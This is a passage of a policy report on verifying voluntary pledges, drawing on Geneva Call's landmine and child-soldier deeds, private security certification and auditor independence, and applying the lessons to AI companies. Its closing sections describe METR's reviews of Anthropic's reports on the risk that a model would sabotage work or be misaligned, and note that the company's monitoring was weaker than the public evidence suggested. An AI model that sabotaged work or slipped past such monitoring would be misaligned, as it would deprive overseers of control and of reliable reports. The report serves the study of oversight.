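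That is weaker than a finding that Puntland had complied with the deed. Mines are small and easy to move, and eight months had passed since the UN report. After the inspection, the Mines Advisory Group, a British organisation, destroyed the 48 mines that the authorities had declared in 2004. It did so in July 2008, and later destroyed another 460 anti-personnel mines. Bongard and Somer do not explain where the 460 came from. They may have had nothing to do with Ethiopia, but they were nearly ten times the number declared.

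The inspection led to the destruction of the declared mines, six years after Puntland had promised it. The authorities had lacked the technical help to destroy them safely, and the deed set no deadline for doing so. No fact-finding mission went to Ethiopia.

### Mindanao: a disputed definition and a late inspection

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought the Philippine government on the island of Mindanao, was one of the first groups to sign. Allegations that it was still using mines soon followed, and Geneva Call sent a mission in 2002. The government, citing security, did not let the mission's foreign members, including its technical experts, visit the relevant places. The mission could still question the MILF, which readily admitted that its fighters had used explosives set off by pulling a string.

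The MILF thought the deed allowed string-pull devices, since a fighter decided when to pull the string. The mission disagreed, holding that only an electronic trigger counted as control by a fighter, because a passer-by could sometimes set off a string-pull device by accident. The MILF agreed to stop using them. This is apparently the only confirmed breach Geneva Call had found among all 41 signatories, and it began at least partly as a disagreement about a definition.

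New allegations came between August and October 2008, when fighting escalated after a planned agreement between the government and the MILF collapsed. Most came from the army and the police, which were not neutral. Geneva Call passed the details to the MILF, which denied some incidents and said that in others it had used permitted weapons. Most civilians had fled the area, so there were few independent witnesses.

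Geneva Call decided to investigate on site, and the MILF quickly agreed. The team did not arrive until November 2009, more than a year after the first allegations, mainly because the government considered the area too dangerous until both sides had suspended their operations. The team had to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the MILF was responsible, and whether its commanders had known or should have known.

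The team interviewed witnesses and inspected devices. It confirmed mine use in two incidents and thought it probable in a third. But several armed groups operated in the area, and the team could not firmly attribute any incident to the MILF, although it thought associated forces were likely involved in one. It therefore never established a breach, and Bongard and Somer think the long delay was probably part of the reason.

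The team recommended that the MILF write the mine ban into its code of conduct and teach it to its fighters. Article 4 had required training and dissemination from the day the group signed, but years of self-reports and routine contact had evidently not ensured that this happened properly. The MILF accepted the advice, and five years later one of its officials told a meeting of signatories that the group had since added provisions to its code through General Order 3 (Geneva Call, 2014). There is no published evidence of whether the fighters' conduct changed.

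### How far to trust the record on mines

One confirmed breach among 41 armed groups in more than a decade is a remarkable record, but the people who compiled it had a stake in it. Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, as did the colleague who wrote their account of Mindanao. They also quote a favourable judgement by the law professor Andrew Clapham, and disclose that he had been on Geneva Call's board. To their credit, they are open about the organisation's shortages of money, staff and expertise in investigating allegations.

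Two outside researchers, Konaev and Fazal (2018), reached a similar view in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, where they say that signatories comply at very high levels. However, much of the evidence they list shows cooperation, such as groups sharing details of their stockpiles and reporting possible violations. A group that cooperates is probably more likely to comply, but it can also choose what to share.

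The groups also chose to sign. Konaev and Fazal found that militarily strong groups seeking their own state were almost 60 per cent more likely to sign than weak ones with the same aim. Such groups want foreign recognition and can more easily fight without mines. Some groups, including the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, had stopped using mines before they signed. From 2006, Geneva Call tried and failed to persuade Colombia's FARC rebels to sign.

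In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tried to separate the effect of signing the deed from existing differences between groups that sign and groups that don't. They used conflict data up to 2009 to compare signatories with other armed groups in the regions where Geneva Call worked. After controlling for factors such as a group's size and control of territory, they found that signatories were no less likely than other groups to use mines.

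They then used a model that estimated three things together: whether the government joined the Ottawa Convention, whether the group signed the deed, and whether the group used mines. In this model, signing made a group significantly less likely to use them. The two results can both be right because Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used mines. Suppose that, without a deed, 60 per cent of the groups that sign would use mines in a given year, compared with 30 per cent of the others. If the deed halves the signatories' rate, both groups end up at 30 per cent, and a simple comparison finds no effect. (These percentages are invented.)

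The same approach had the opposite result for governments. Those that had joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines, but this apparent effect disappeared once Gleditsch and colleagues accounted for the fact that governments not using mines were more likely to join. The researchers suggest that armed groups may value the recognition that signing brings or be more vulnerable to monitoring. The second explanation would support the case for inspections, but Geneva Call had told the researchers that its monitoring missions were not yet systematic or regular.

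This is the best independent evidence that the deed works, but it appears only in the more complicated model, which depends on assumptions about why groups sign. The database also includes explosives that fighters set off by remote control, which the deed allows, so a group could comply fully and still be recorded as using mines.

Mines are also unusually easy for inspectors to monitor. Explosions rarely go unnoticed, and inspectors can count a stockpile and watch its destruction. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, eventually destroyed 20,493 mines, according to Geneva Call. Production and transfers are much harder to detect, as the Puntland case showed.

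Governments are a bigger obstacle to inspections than armed groups are. Turkey, for example, has consistently denied Geneva Call access. Konaev and Fazal report that the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia decided not to sign because the government would not allow verification missions. The rebels feared that without them they could not disprove false accusations. Inspections can therefore make a pledge more attractive to a group that intends to keep it.

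Geneva Call says in *How we work* that it might suspend dialogue, report violations publicly and possibly repudiate a deed if a group persistently refused to address serious violations, and that this "has never occurred". It has published a confirmed breach at least once, but the group concerned took corrective action. The lack of repudiations could mean that signatories always correct their conduct eventually, or that Geneva Call is reluctant to lose access to them. It also trains and advises the groups it inspects, and it needs their cooperation for all of this work.

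### Children, sexual violence and health care

Geneva Call has since written four more deeds, on children (2010), sexual violence and gender discrimination (2012), health care (2018) and starvation (2021). Of these, outsiders know most about how well groups have kept the deed on children. Compliance with it has been much worse than with the deed on mines.

The People's Protection Units (YPG), a Kurdish force in northern Syria, signed a pledge against using child soldiers in mid-2014. According to Human Rights Watch's *Syria Kurdish forces violating child soldier ban* (2015), the YPG promised to release all fighters under 18 within a month, and a month later it released 149 children. But over the following year Human Rights Watch documented more children joining and fighting. It listed 59 alleged cases, ten involving children under 15, and the YPG promised to follow them up.

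Geneva Call visited the YPG in 2015 and discussed the allegations with it, but the recruitment continued. The UN later found 224 cases of child recruitment by the YPG and its women's units, nearly five times the number for 2016, according to Arab News' *YPG ‘recruiting displaced children from camps’*. Syria Direct's *SDF continues to recruit child soldiers, despite pledges to stop the practice* reports a total of at least 911 between January 2014 and September 2020, with a sharp fall in 2020. Better counting may explain some of the earlier increase, but the YPG almost certainly broke its promise repeatedly. The UN Secretary-General still listed it for recruiting and using children in 2026, according to Watchlist's *Syria*.

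The armed wing of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an allied group from Turkey, had signed in 2013. It promised only to stop recruiting children under 16 and to keep those aged 16 to 18 away from combat. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq armed groups using child soldiers* (2016) says PKK officials did not answer when asked whether the group had penalised any commanders for breaking its rules.

In its summary of the 2014 meeting, Geneva Call listed as an achievement that signatories had "abided by" the ban on recruiting and using children. Under challenges, it listed allegations that two of the thirteen signatories had newly recruited children and continued to use them. The claim of compliance is true only if those allegations were false, and Geneva Call had not finished investigating them.

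A commitment not to recruit children is harder to keep and to verify than one not to use mines. Inspectors may struggle to establish a recruit's age, and some children want to join or have no family to return to. The YPG was also fighting the Islamic State along a front of about 450 kilometres, which made it hard to turn volunteers away. Many groups that had signed the mine deed, by contrast, could manage without mines.

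The deed may have done some good even where groups broke it. The YPG released the 149 children. In its report for 2018 on the Agenda for Humanity website, Geneva Call described another case in which a signatory investigated reports of child recruitment and sent some of the children home.

Twelve groups had signed the deed on sexual violence by November 2014. Geneva Call reported that they had complied, but there appears to be no independent assessment. Victims often stay silent because they fear stigma and reprisals, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a group has complied. In August 2019 the APCLS, a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, became the first group to sign the deed on health care. Wenk's *Geneva Call and the APCLS, Deed of Commitment on Health Care* reprints the text, which contains the same consent to inspections and makes commanders responsible for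 their subordinates. No record of compliance seems to be public.

### What carries over to AI companies

An AI pledge could copy the consent to inspections in Article 3 almost word for word. When they signed, companies would agree that a named body could inspect their test environments and related records whenever it chose. If a company later refused, outsiders would know it had broken the pledge, even if they never learned what was in the records. The White House Accord instead leaves each company to arrange access with an auditor it hires.

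Inspectors would also need a rule as narrow as the ban on mines. They can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet far more easily than they can check whether a model "behaves as intended". Even a narrow rule needs careful definitions, as the argument over string-pull explosives showed. Engineers might honestly disagree about whether an environment counts as cut off if it can download software from one approved server. The signatories should settle such questions before the first inspection.

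If a standing inspector visited every signatory routinely, no company would have to accuse a rival to start an inspection. The Accord has only six signatories, so its inspector would need to make far fewer visits than Geneva Call does and would not have to work in war zones.

Other parts of the precedent apply less well to AI companies. Signing in Geneva gives armed groups a rare form of recognition, which AI companies need less because their leaders already meet presidents. The mine deed lets a group restrict inspectors only for imperative security reasons, and a company would probably demand wider exceptions to protect its trade secrets.

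Evidence also disappears faster. An engineer can delete a test environment in minutes, and a team that arrived a year later, as one did in Mindanao, might find that the company had retired the model too. A pledge could require companies to keep the logs of every test for, say, two years, and to store a copy where their own engineers cannot alter it.

The YPG's record suggests that access alone may not be enough. Geneva Call could visit, and the UN and human rights organisations published many cases, yet the recruitment continued for years. The deed's only sanction was bad publicity. It might hurt an AI company more than an armed group, because customers can switch to a competitor, but only if they care about the breach and the competitor has a better record.

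## Certification, site visits and complaints among private security companies

A private security company that loses its good standing can lose contracts, while an armed group that breaks its deed risks little more than its reputation. Security companies guard embassies, oil fields, mines and ships, often with weapons and in countries with weak courts. Many have promised to follow a shared code of conduct and to train their guards in it. Of all the pledges in other industries, this is the most similar to a promise by AI companies to teach their staff common safety rules.

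### The code and the killings behind it

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Iraqi courts could not try them because foreign contractors had immunity from Iraqi law. A US jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

In 2008, a year after the shooting, 17 governments agreed on the Montreux Document, an initiative of Switzerland and the ICRC. It sets out what international law already requires of states that hire or host such companies in wartime, and adds a list of good practices. The companies' own text followed in November 2010, according to ICoCA's *2019-2020 Annual Report* (2020). (ICoCA is the International Code of Conduct Association, which oversees the companies that have joined.)

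The current version of ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021) requires guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid force and never to use more than is strictly necessary. They may fire at people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may guard or question detainees only if a state has hired their company to do so and they have training in the relevant law.

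Companies must also provide "sufficient training to ensure Personnel are capable" of following the Code, and keep records of attendance and results. This requirement is stricter than the EU's duty to support AI literacy, because a company violates it if its guards attend a course but still can't apply the rules. ICoCA's *Weapons Training* (2022) adds that guards should train on a weapon before carrying it, and again at least every 12 months.

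The Code creates no legal obligations of its own. But companies must write it into their contracts with guards and subcontractors, so those who breach it can still lose a job or a contract.

### Joining the association

The signatories gave themselves 18 months to set up independent oversight but took nearly three years. The oversight association began operating in September 2013, according to *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (Buzatu, 2015), written by the official who led the work. Governments, companies and civil society organisations each have four of the twelve seats on its board.

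A company can join at one of three levels. Certified members have passed an outside audit, transitional members have promised to pass one by a set date, and affiliates have no such deadline. The table combines ICoCA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), each of which covers a year ending on 31 October.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
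| Certified members | 58 | 67 | 85 |
| Transitional members | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Affiliates | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| All companies | 127 | 157 | 177 |
| Complaints received in the year | 2 | No figure | 9 |
| Companies removed in the year | 0 | No figure | 0 |

By April 2026 the total had reached 189, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) checks an applicant mainly by reading its policies. In August 2024 it made NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, a transitional member based on such a review and the company's promise to get certified by the end of 2026 (ICoCA, 2024). A reviewer can tell from the policies whether a company has a rule on the use of force, but not whether its guards know about it.

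A transitional member that misses its deadline loses its membership but may become an affiliate. A company can therefore stay linked to the association for years without passing an outside audit, although affiliates must file the same yearly reports as members.

### What a certificate covers

To get certified, a company first has a certification body audit it against one of three standards: ISO 18788, PSC.1 or, for armed guards on ships, ISO 28007. The association then makes its own assessment. Security Today's *ASIS International Receives ANSI Approval for Private Security Service Provider Standard* (2012) describes PSC.1 as a way for companies to show that they conform to the Code's principles. The committee that wrote PSC.1 had more than 200 members from 24 countries.

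ISO 18788 and PSC.1 are standards for management systems, so an auditor checks whether the company has a rule on the use of force, whether somebody is responsible for it, and whether managers record incidents and act on them. The audit can expose a missing rule or a gap in the training records, but an auditor who visits for a few days is very unlikely to see a guard beat an intruder at night.

Critics of certification usually say that it tests paperwork more than conduct, and the wording of the certificates supports them. When ICoCA (2025) recertified SGA Security, which works in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, it attested that the company's "systems and policies" fully met the Code's principles. That certificate runs until September 2028, but it relies on an ISO 18788 certificate that was valid only until June 2026. A client in 2027 would need to check that SGA had renewed the ISO certificate.

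Companies can also influence the standards they are audited against. One company asked the association to recognise a Chinese national standard, according to ICoCA's *Q3 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The standard overlaps with ISO 18788 by 95 per cent, but its drafters had replaced references to international law and to bodies like ICoCA with Chinese equivalents. These changes matter a great deal because ICoCA's code is based on international law. The compliance committee split five to one on the request, but the minutes do not record whether the majority supported it.

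The number of accepted certification bodies rose from 8 in 2023 to 15 in June 2025, according to ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). This makes certification easier to get in countries such as Egypt, but it also gives companies, which normally choose and pay their certifier, a better chance of finding a lenient one.

ICoCA's *Certification* responds to the criticism by saying that certification is "not a one-time compliance exercise". Certified companies remain subject to yearly reports, visits and complaints. The Code calls certification only one element of a larger effort. This is a fair description of the design, so whether the criticism holds depends on how much of the other monitoring reaches the guards.

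### The yearly self-assessment

Every member and affiliate must assess itself each year. The association compares the answers with about 550 indicators and sends each company detailed feedback. After this feedback, several companies introduced policies they had lacked, such as those on reporting incidents and preventing sexual exploitation. The companies' policies were better overall in 2022 than in 2021, though the association concluded that the companies could do much more training.

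The association uses the same indicators every year, so it can see whether a company's policies are improving. But it mostly learns about policies and procedures, and it does not treat the gaps it finds as breaches of the Code.

The companies' reports on their own conduct are hard to believe. ICoCA noted that no member company reported registering any complaints or incidents in the year to October 2023. It had 76 members at the end of that year. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of registering a complaint or incident in a year, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about 2 per cent. For companies with armed guards in war zones, 5 per cent is surely too low. Members either weren't recording incidents or weren't reporting them to the association.

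### Whether guards know the rules

The association offers online courses on the Code. By October 2023 guards and other staff had completed them more than 1,400 times. About 500 people from 26 companies had finished a newer course on the use of force, which had been available for six months, only in English. These are small numbers for an industry that employs around 100,000 people in Uganda alone, although companies also run their own courses.

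In 2023 researchers surveyed about 1,000 guards in each of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda for the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). In Tanzania only a quarter had received even basic human rights training. Most guards in the other two countries had received some, but ICoCA considered it insufficient. The surveys covered the whole industry, so they do not show whether ICoCA members train their guards better than other companies do. Sorting the answers by employer would have shown this with little extra work.

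The guards also described pressures that training would not remove. In Uganda 71 per cent regularly worked seven days a week, and in Kenya 68 per cent said they earned less than the minimum wage. Between 30 and 40 per cent in each country said that poor conditions forced guards into unlawful behaviour.

### Site visits

ICoCA's *Monitoring* lists spot checks and planned reviews among its methods. The annual reports describe many trips but do not give the number of inspections. In the year to October 2023, staff visited at least nine countries. Their stated objectives were to discuss the Code with members, meet companies that might join, and talk to clients, civil society and regulators, but did not include inspecting guards at work. Staff did check several Ugandan companies the following year.

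When the association consulted companies on its strategy, many asked for more regular compliance checks, and even audits, because these would make membership more credible to clients. Inspections benefit careful companies because less careful competitors would fail them.

The best-documented inspection took place in December 2024 at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. Eight months earlier, UN human rights experts had written about alleged abuses at the mine and mentioned the certified company that guards it, a subsidiary of SGA. The association's team interviewed guards, mine managers, police, local people and civil society groups. It found no credible evidence that the company had taken part in abuses or broken the Code.

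The team did not investigate the police, who also provide security at the mine, so its finding clears one company but does not establish what happened to the alleged victims. The team gave its detailed report to SGA and the mine's owner, Barrick, and published a summary. Barrick is an observer at the association, a status for clients and others who support the Code.

The association's staff had also visited another Tanzanian mine in 2023 to document SGA's work there as a model for others, and in March 2026 they held an award ceremony for SGA in Kenya. An organisation that recruits, advises and honours companies will find it awkward to condemn one, as Geneva Call might with the armed groups it works with, though this doesn't mean that the North Mara finding was wrong.

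Between visits, the association follows the news in several languages and relies on civil society groups for information. The 60 groups that are members come from 25 countries, while the companies work in 96 countries and ten sea areas, so in most of those countries the association has no local member to report violations of the Code.

### Complaints and removal

A complaint can reveal what auditors and inspectors would not see. But the victim must know that the Code exists, know which company employed the guard, and feel safe enough to complain. Guards who complain about their employer may lose their jobs.

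The published figures are small and not quite consistent. The annual report gives nine complaints for the year to October 2025, plus nine against organisations that were not security companies, which the association rejected. A table on ICoCA's website gives 14 for 2025, ten of them against members. The table may cover the whole calendar year, which would explain that difference. It also gives a total of 57 complaints since the association began, up from 44 in October 2023. That increase of 13 is smaller than the 14 listed for 2025 alone, so some complaints were either reclassified or miscounted.

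By October 2023 the association had closed all 44 complaints it had received, but this does not show whether it found against the company or whether the complainant received a remedy. Only four of the 44 alleged a breach of the Code, whereas all 14 complaints in 2025 did. Worse conduct may explain the rise in alleged breaches, but a better-known complaints process and a larger membership are at least as likely to. In 2023 the association was revising the process to make it more accessible and planned to advertise it afterwards.

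Companies are rarely removed. The website table lists one removal in 2025, but not for either of the two reasons it itemises: failing to submit the self-assessment and failing to cooperate in good faith. It has no entry for suspensions. In April 2026 the association told its board that significant problems were also rare when companies renewed their certificates, and credited its continuous monitoring. Monitoring may be the reason, but the association would also find few problems if it seldom looked closely.

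### Contracts that require membership

The strongest pressure on the association's companies comes from their clients. Its staff told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements largely drive membership growth, and that clients account for about 90 per cent of demand. Swiss embassies have also required certification in their contracts.

In southern Iraq, TotalEnergies and a growing number of other oil companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, require membership or certification. By March 2024, at least 29 of the roughly 80 licensed security companies thought to be working in Iraq had joined the association. Ugandan companies had shown little interest before 2023, but several joined after the builders of the East African Crude Oil Pipeline began to mention the association in their tenders.

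Such contracts make removal a serious penalty. As an invented example, suppose that training guards properly costs a company $100,000 a year, and that membership brings it contracts worth $1 million a year in profit. Training then pays for itself if skipping it carries more than a one in ten chance of losing a year's membership. The real chance can't be estimated from one removal among about 180 companies, because nobody knows how many companies broke the Code. But with so few published inspections, the chance is probably much lower than one in ten.

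Clients' managers see the guards every day and could raise problems themselves, but a client that wants intruders kept out may not mind how the guards do it. Some clients care only about price, as board members complained in June 2025. Certified companies also hand work to smaller subcontractors. The Code requires subcontractors to follow the same rules, but the association still lists stronger oversight of them as a priority.

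Governments have been slower to join than companies. Ten were members in April 2026, up from seven in October 2023. In the year to October 2023, the association stopped requiring member governments to report on how they apply the Montreux Document and the Code, so it now requires less of them than of its smallest affiliate.

### The Voluntary Principles

Oil and mining companies have their own pledge, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which they agreed with governments and campaign groups in 2000. Soldiers and police often guard their sites, but companies can't order them to take a course. The companies therefore promise to support human rights training for these forces, and they can keep this promise even if few soldiers are trained.

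There is plenty of training material for the Voluntary Principles, but much less evidence of compliance. The *VPSHR Training Course* (2018) runs to more than 500 pages, with modules on human rights, the duties of security staff and the use of force. Participating companies report on their efforts each year, but nobody certifies them, and the reports contain little information about how the soldiers at a particular mine behave. In April 2026, ICoCA's executive director told its board that some of the participating companies fell short of what the association would expect, particularly in their supply chains. He is not a neutral judge, because he heads a neighbouring scheme that wants their business.

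### A similar scheme for AI developers

Government departments and large companies that buy AI services could make membership of a similar association a condition of their contracts. Their threat to buy elsewhere would be weaker than in Iraq, where a client can choose among dozens of security companies. Only a few developers offer the most capable models, and a buyer may not want to give one up over a missing certificate.

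A three-year certificate would also last too long for AI, just as reports every four years would come too late. The certifier could instead repeat the main tests whenever a company releases a new frontier model, and check the company's general procedures once a year.

The association could check training by sending every engineer an anonymous annual questionnaire that asks how to seal a test environment and whether their manager allows time to do it. Engineers are better placed to complain than villagers near a mine because they know the rules and can see when a colleague breaks them, but they would need protection from dismissal.

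AI companies would probably want seats on the board, and the security association's experience is a reason to be careful about the voting rules. The association's board can adopt resolutions only if at least two directors from each of the three groups attend. In April 2026 too few industry directors came, so the meeting could not formally decide anything. Nothing suggests that they stayed away on purpose, but under the same rule AI companies could block a decision to expel one of their own by not attending.

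## Outside auditors: who chooses them, who pays and what they see

Private security companies normally choose and pay the firms that certify them, and the White House Accord leaves AI companies free to do the same with their external auditors. An auditor picked this way can still do a meaningful review, as National Law Review pointed out, but its credibility depends on the safeguards for its independence and the scope of the audit. Researchers studying factories found that who chose and paid the auditor had a very large effect. The record for AI companies is short and consists mostly of one organisation's reviews of one company.

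### Where a company can influence an audit

Suppose an AI company hires an auditor to check whether its test environments keep models off the internet. The audit has seven steps, and the company can influence every one without lying.

| Step | What happens | How the company can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both sides agree which controls, models and dates the audit covers | Leave out the newest model or the weakest team |
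| Access | The auditor reads records, uses internal tools and interviews staff | Choose the records, the tools and the staff |
| Standard of evidence | The auditor decides how much proof a conclusion needs | Allow too little time for anything but a weak conclusion |
| Draft | The auditor writes up the findings | Let the auditor know that next year's contract is undecided |
| Company comments | The company corrects errors and marks secrets | Press for softer wording, or call embarrassing facts secret |
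| Publication | The auditor or the company releases a report | Delay it, shorten it or block it |
| Follow-up | The auditor checks whether the company has fixed the faults | Declare them fixed and end the contract |

What auditors are allowed to see probably matters most. Suppose a company has 50 test environments, five of them badly sealed. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the company chooses, it can show the auditor all 45 properly sealed environments and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

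Accountants distinguish between reasonable assurance, where the auditor has done enough work to conclude that the accounts are right, and limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest they were wrong. A company that gives its auditor two weeks will get limited assurance at best, and may not say so in its press release.

Some of the company's influence is useful. Engineers can correct an auditor who has misread a log, and a company needs time to close a security hole before it becomes public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. A fixed limit would stop a reasonable delay from turning into suppression. Researchers who find flaws in other people's software often allow 90 days.

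### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to hire its own auditor and negotiate the fee. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could order the worst offenders to close.

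In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to some factories, again chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
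- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is consistent with auditors choosing convenient numbers. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so dishonest auditors alone do not explain the old system's false reports.

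The factories also polluted less. Emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from a regulator who now received accurate figures.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Re-checks are probably hard to do without, because if a second team re-measures one in five of an auditor's reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection on all ten.

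An AI pledge could copy all four changes, but it would lack two conditions that were present in Gujarat. A second team could measure a factory's pollution again within weeks, whereas much of what the Accord promises is too vague to re-check. The factories also cleaned up because a regulator with legal powers read the reports, while under the Accord a committee of the company's own board reads them.

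### What makes factory auditors report more

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and unpaid overtime. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when the factory had paid for the audit, when a member had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

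These auditors were not assigned at random, and Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, since the true number was unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits may also have fewer violations. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which did use random assignment, so who pays probably explains at least part of it.

The finding on repeat visits complicates AI audits, because an auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works and would be most useful just when it had become familiar with the company. But the finding is about individual auditors, so an audit organisation could change the team while keeping its knowledge of the company.

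### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has publicly examined Anthropic more often than any other outsider has. Payment is not much of a problem. According to METR, it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage. It also depends on companies for access, which may give it a stronger reason to be tactful than a fee would.

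METR's access grew during 2026. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of successive drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and an unredacted version of the report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR was still reviewing a document and its supporting evidence.

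Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for a later study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

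In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and that Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

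METR has tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions while finding the arguments for them too weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have rejected the claim. It accepted the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model.

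In its October 2026 review, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities will stop providing that reassurance as models improve, and METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

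These criticisms show no sign that the auditor has gone easy on a client it knows well. The steps between draft and publication have also been unusually visible. For its March and May reviews, METR published one review of Anthropic's original text and another of the revised text, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see what the company changed after hearing the criticism, although a better-argued report does not by itself make a model safer.

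### What redaction kept from the public

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's study of research speed, a much wider right than it has over the work of the six embedded employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

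Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, adding to the danger METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it applies to.

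In this case an outsider was able to compare a company's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

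Similarly, in the October review on misalignment, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases the withheld material was less favorable than the public material, which is a reason to read the public part of a company's report with some suspicion.

A report with important material removed can look as complete as one without such cuts, so even a short statement about redactions is very useful. METR included one with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

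### What the reviews say about compliance

METR mostly assessed whether Anthropic's claims about risk were well supported, which overlaps only partly with whether the company has kept its pledges. The remark about monitoring comes closest to the external auditor's role under the Accord, which is to assess whether a company's controls work. Through these reviews, Anthropic also let an outsider criticise it in public several times in one year, before and after it signed the Accord.

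They do not cover whether Anthropic's internal team gets faults fixed, whether its board committee acts on bad news, or whether engineers follow the rules when a release is near. Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic. METR could question this evidence, but for most of the year it could not search for records it had not been offered. The six embedded employees may be able to do so. Their reports will also be the first real test of the narrower redaction rules.

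### Whether staff can talk to an evaluator

An auditor with good access to computers still needs people to explain what is missing from the records. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they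 feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

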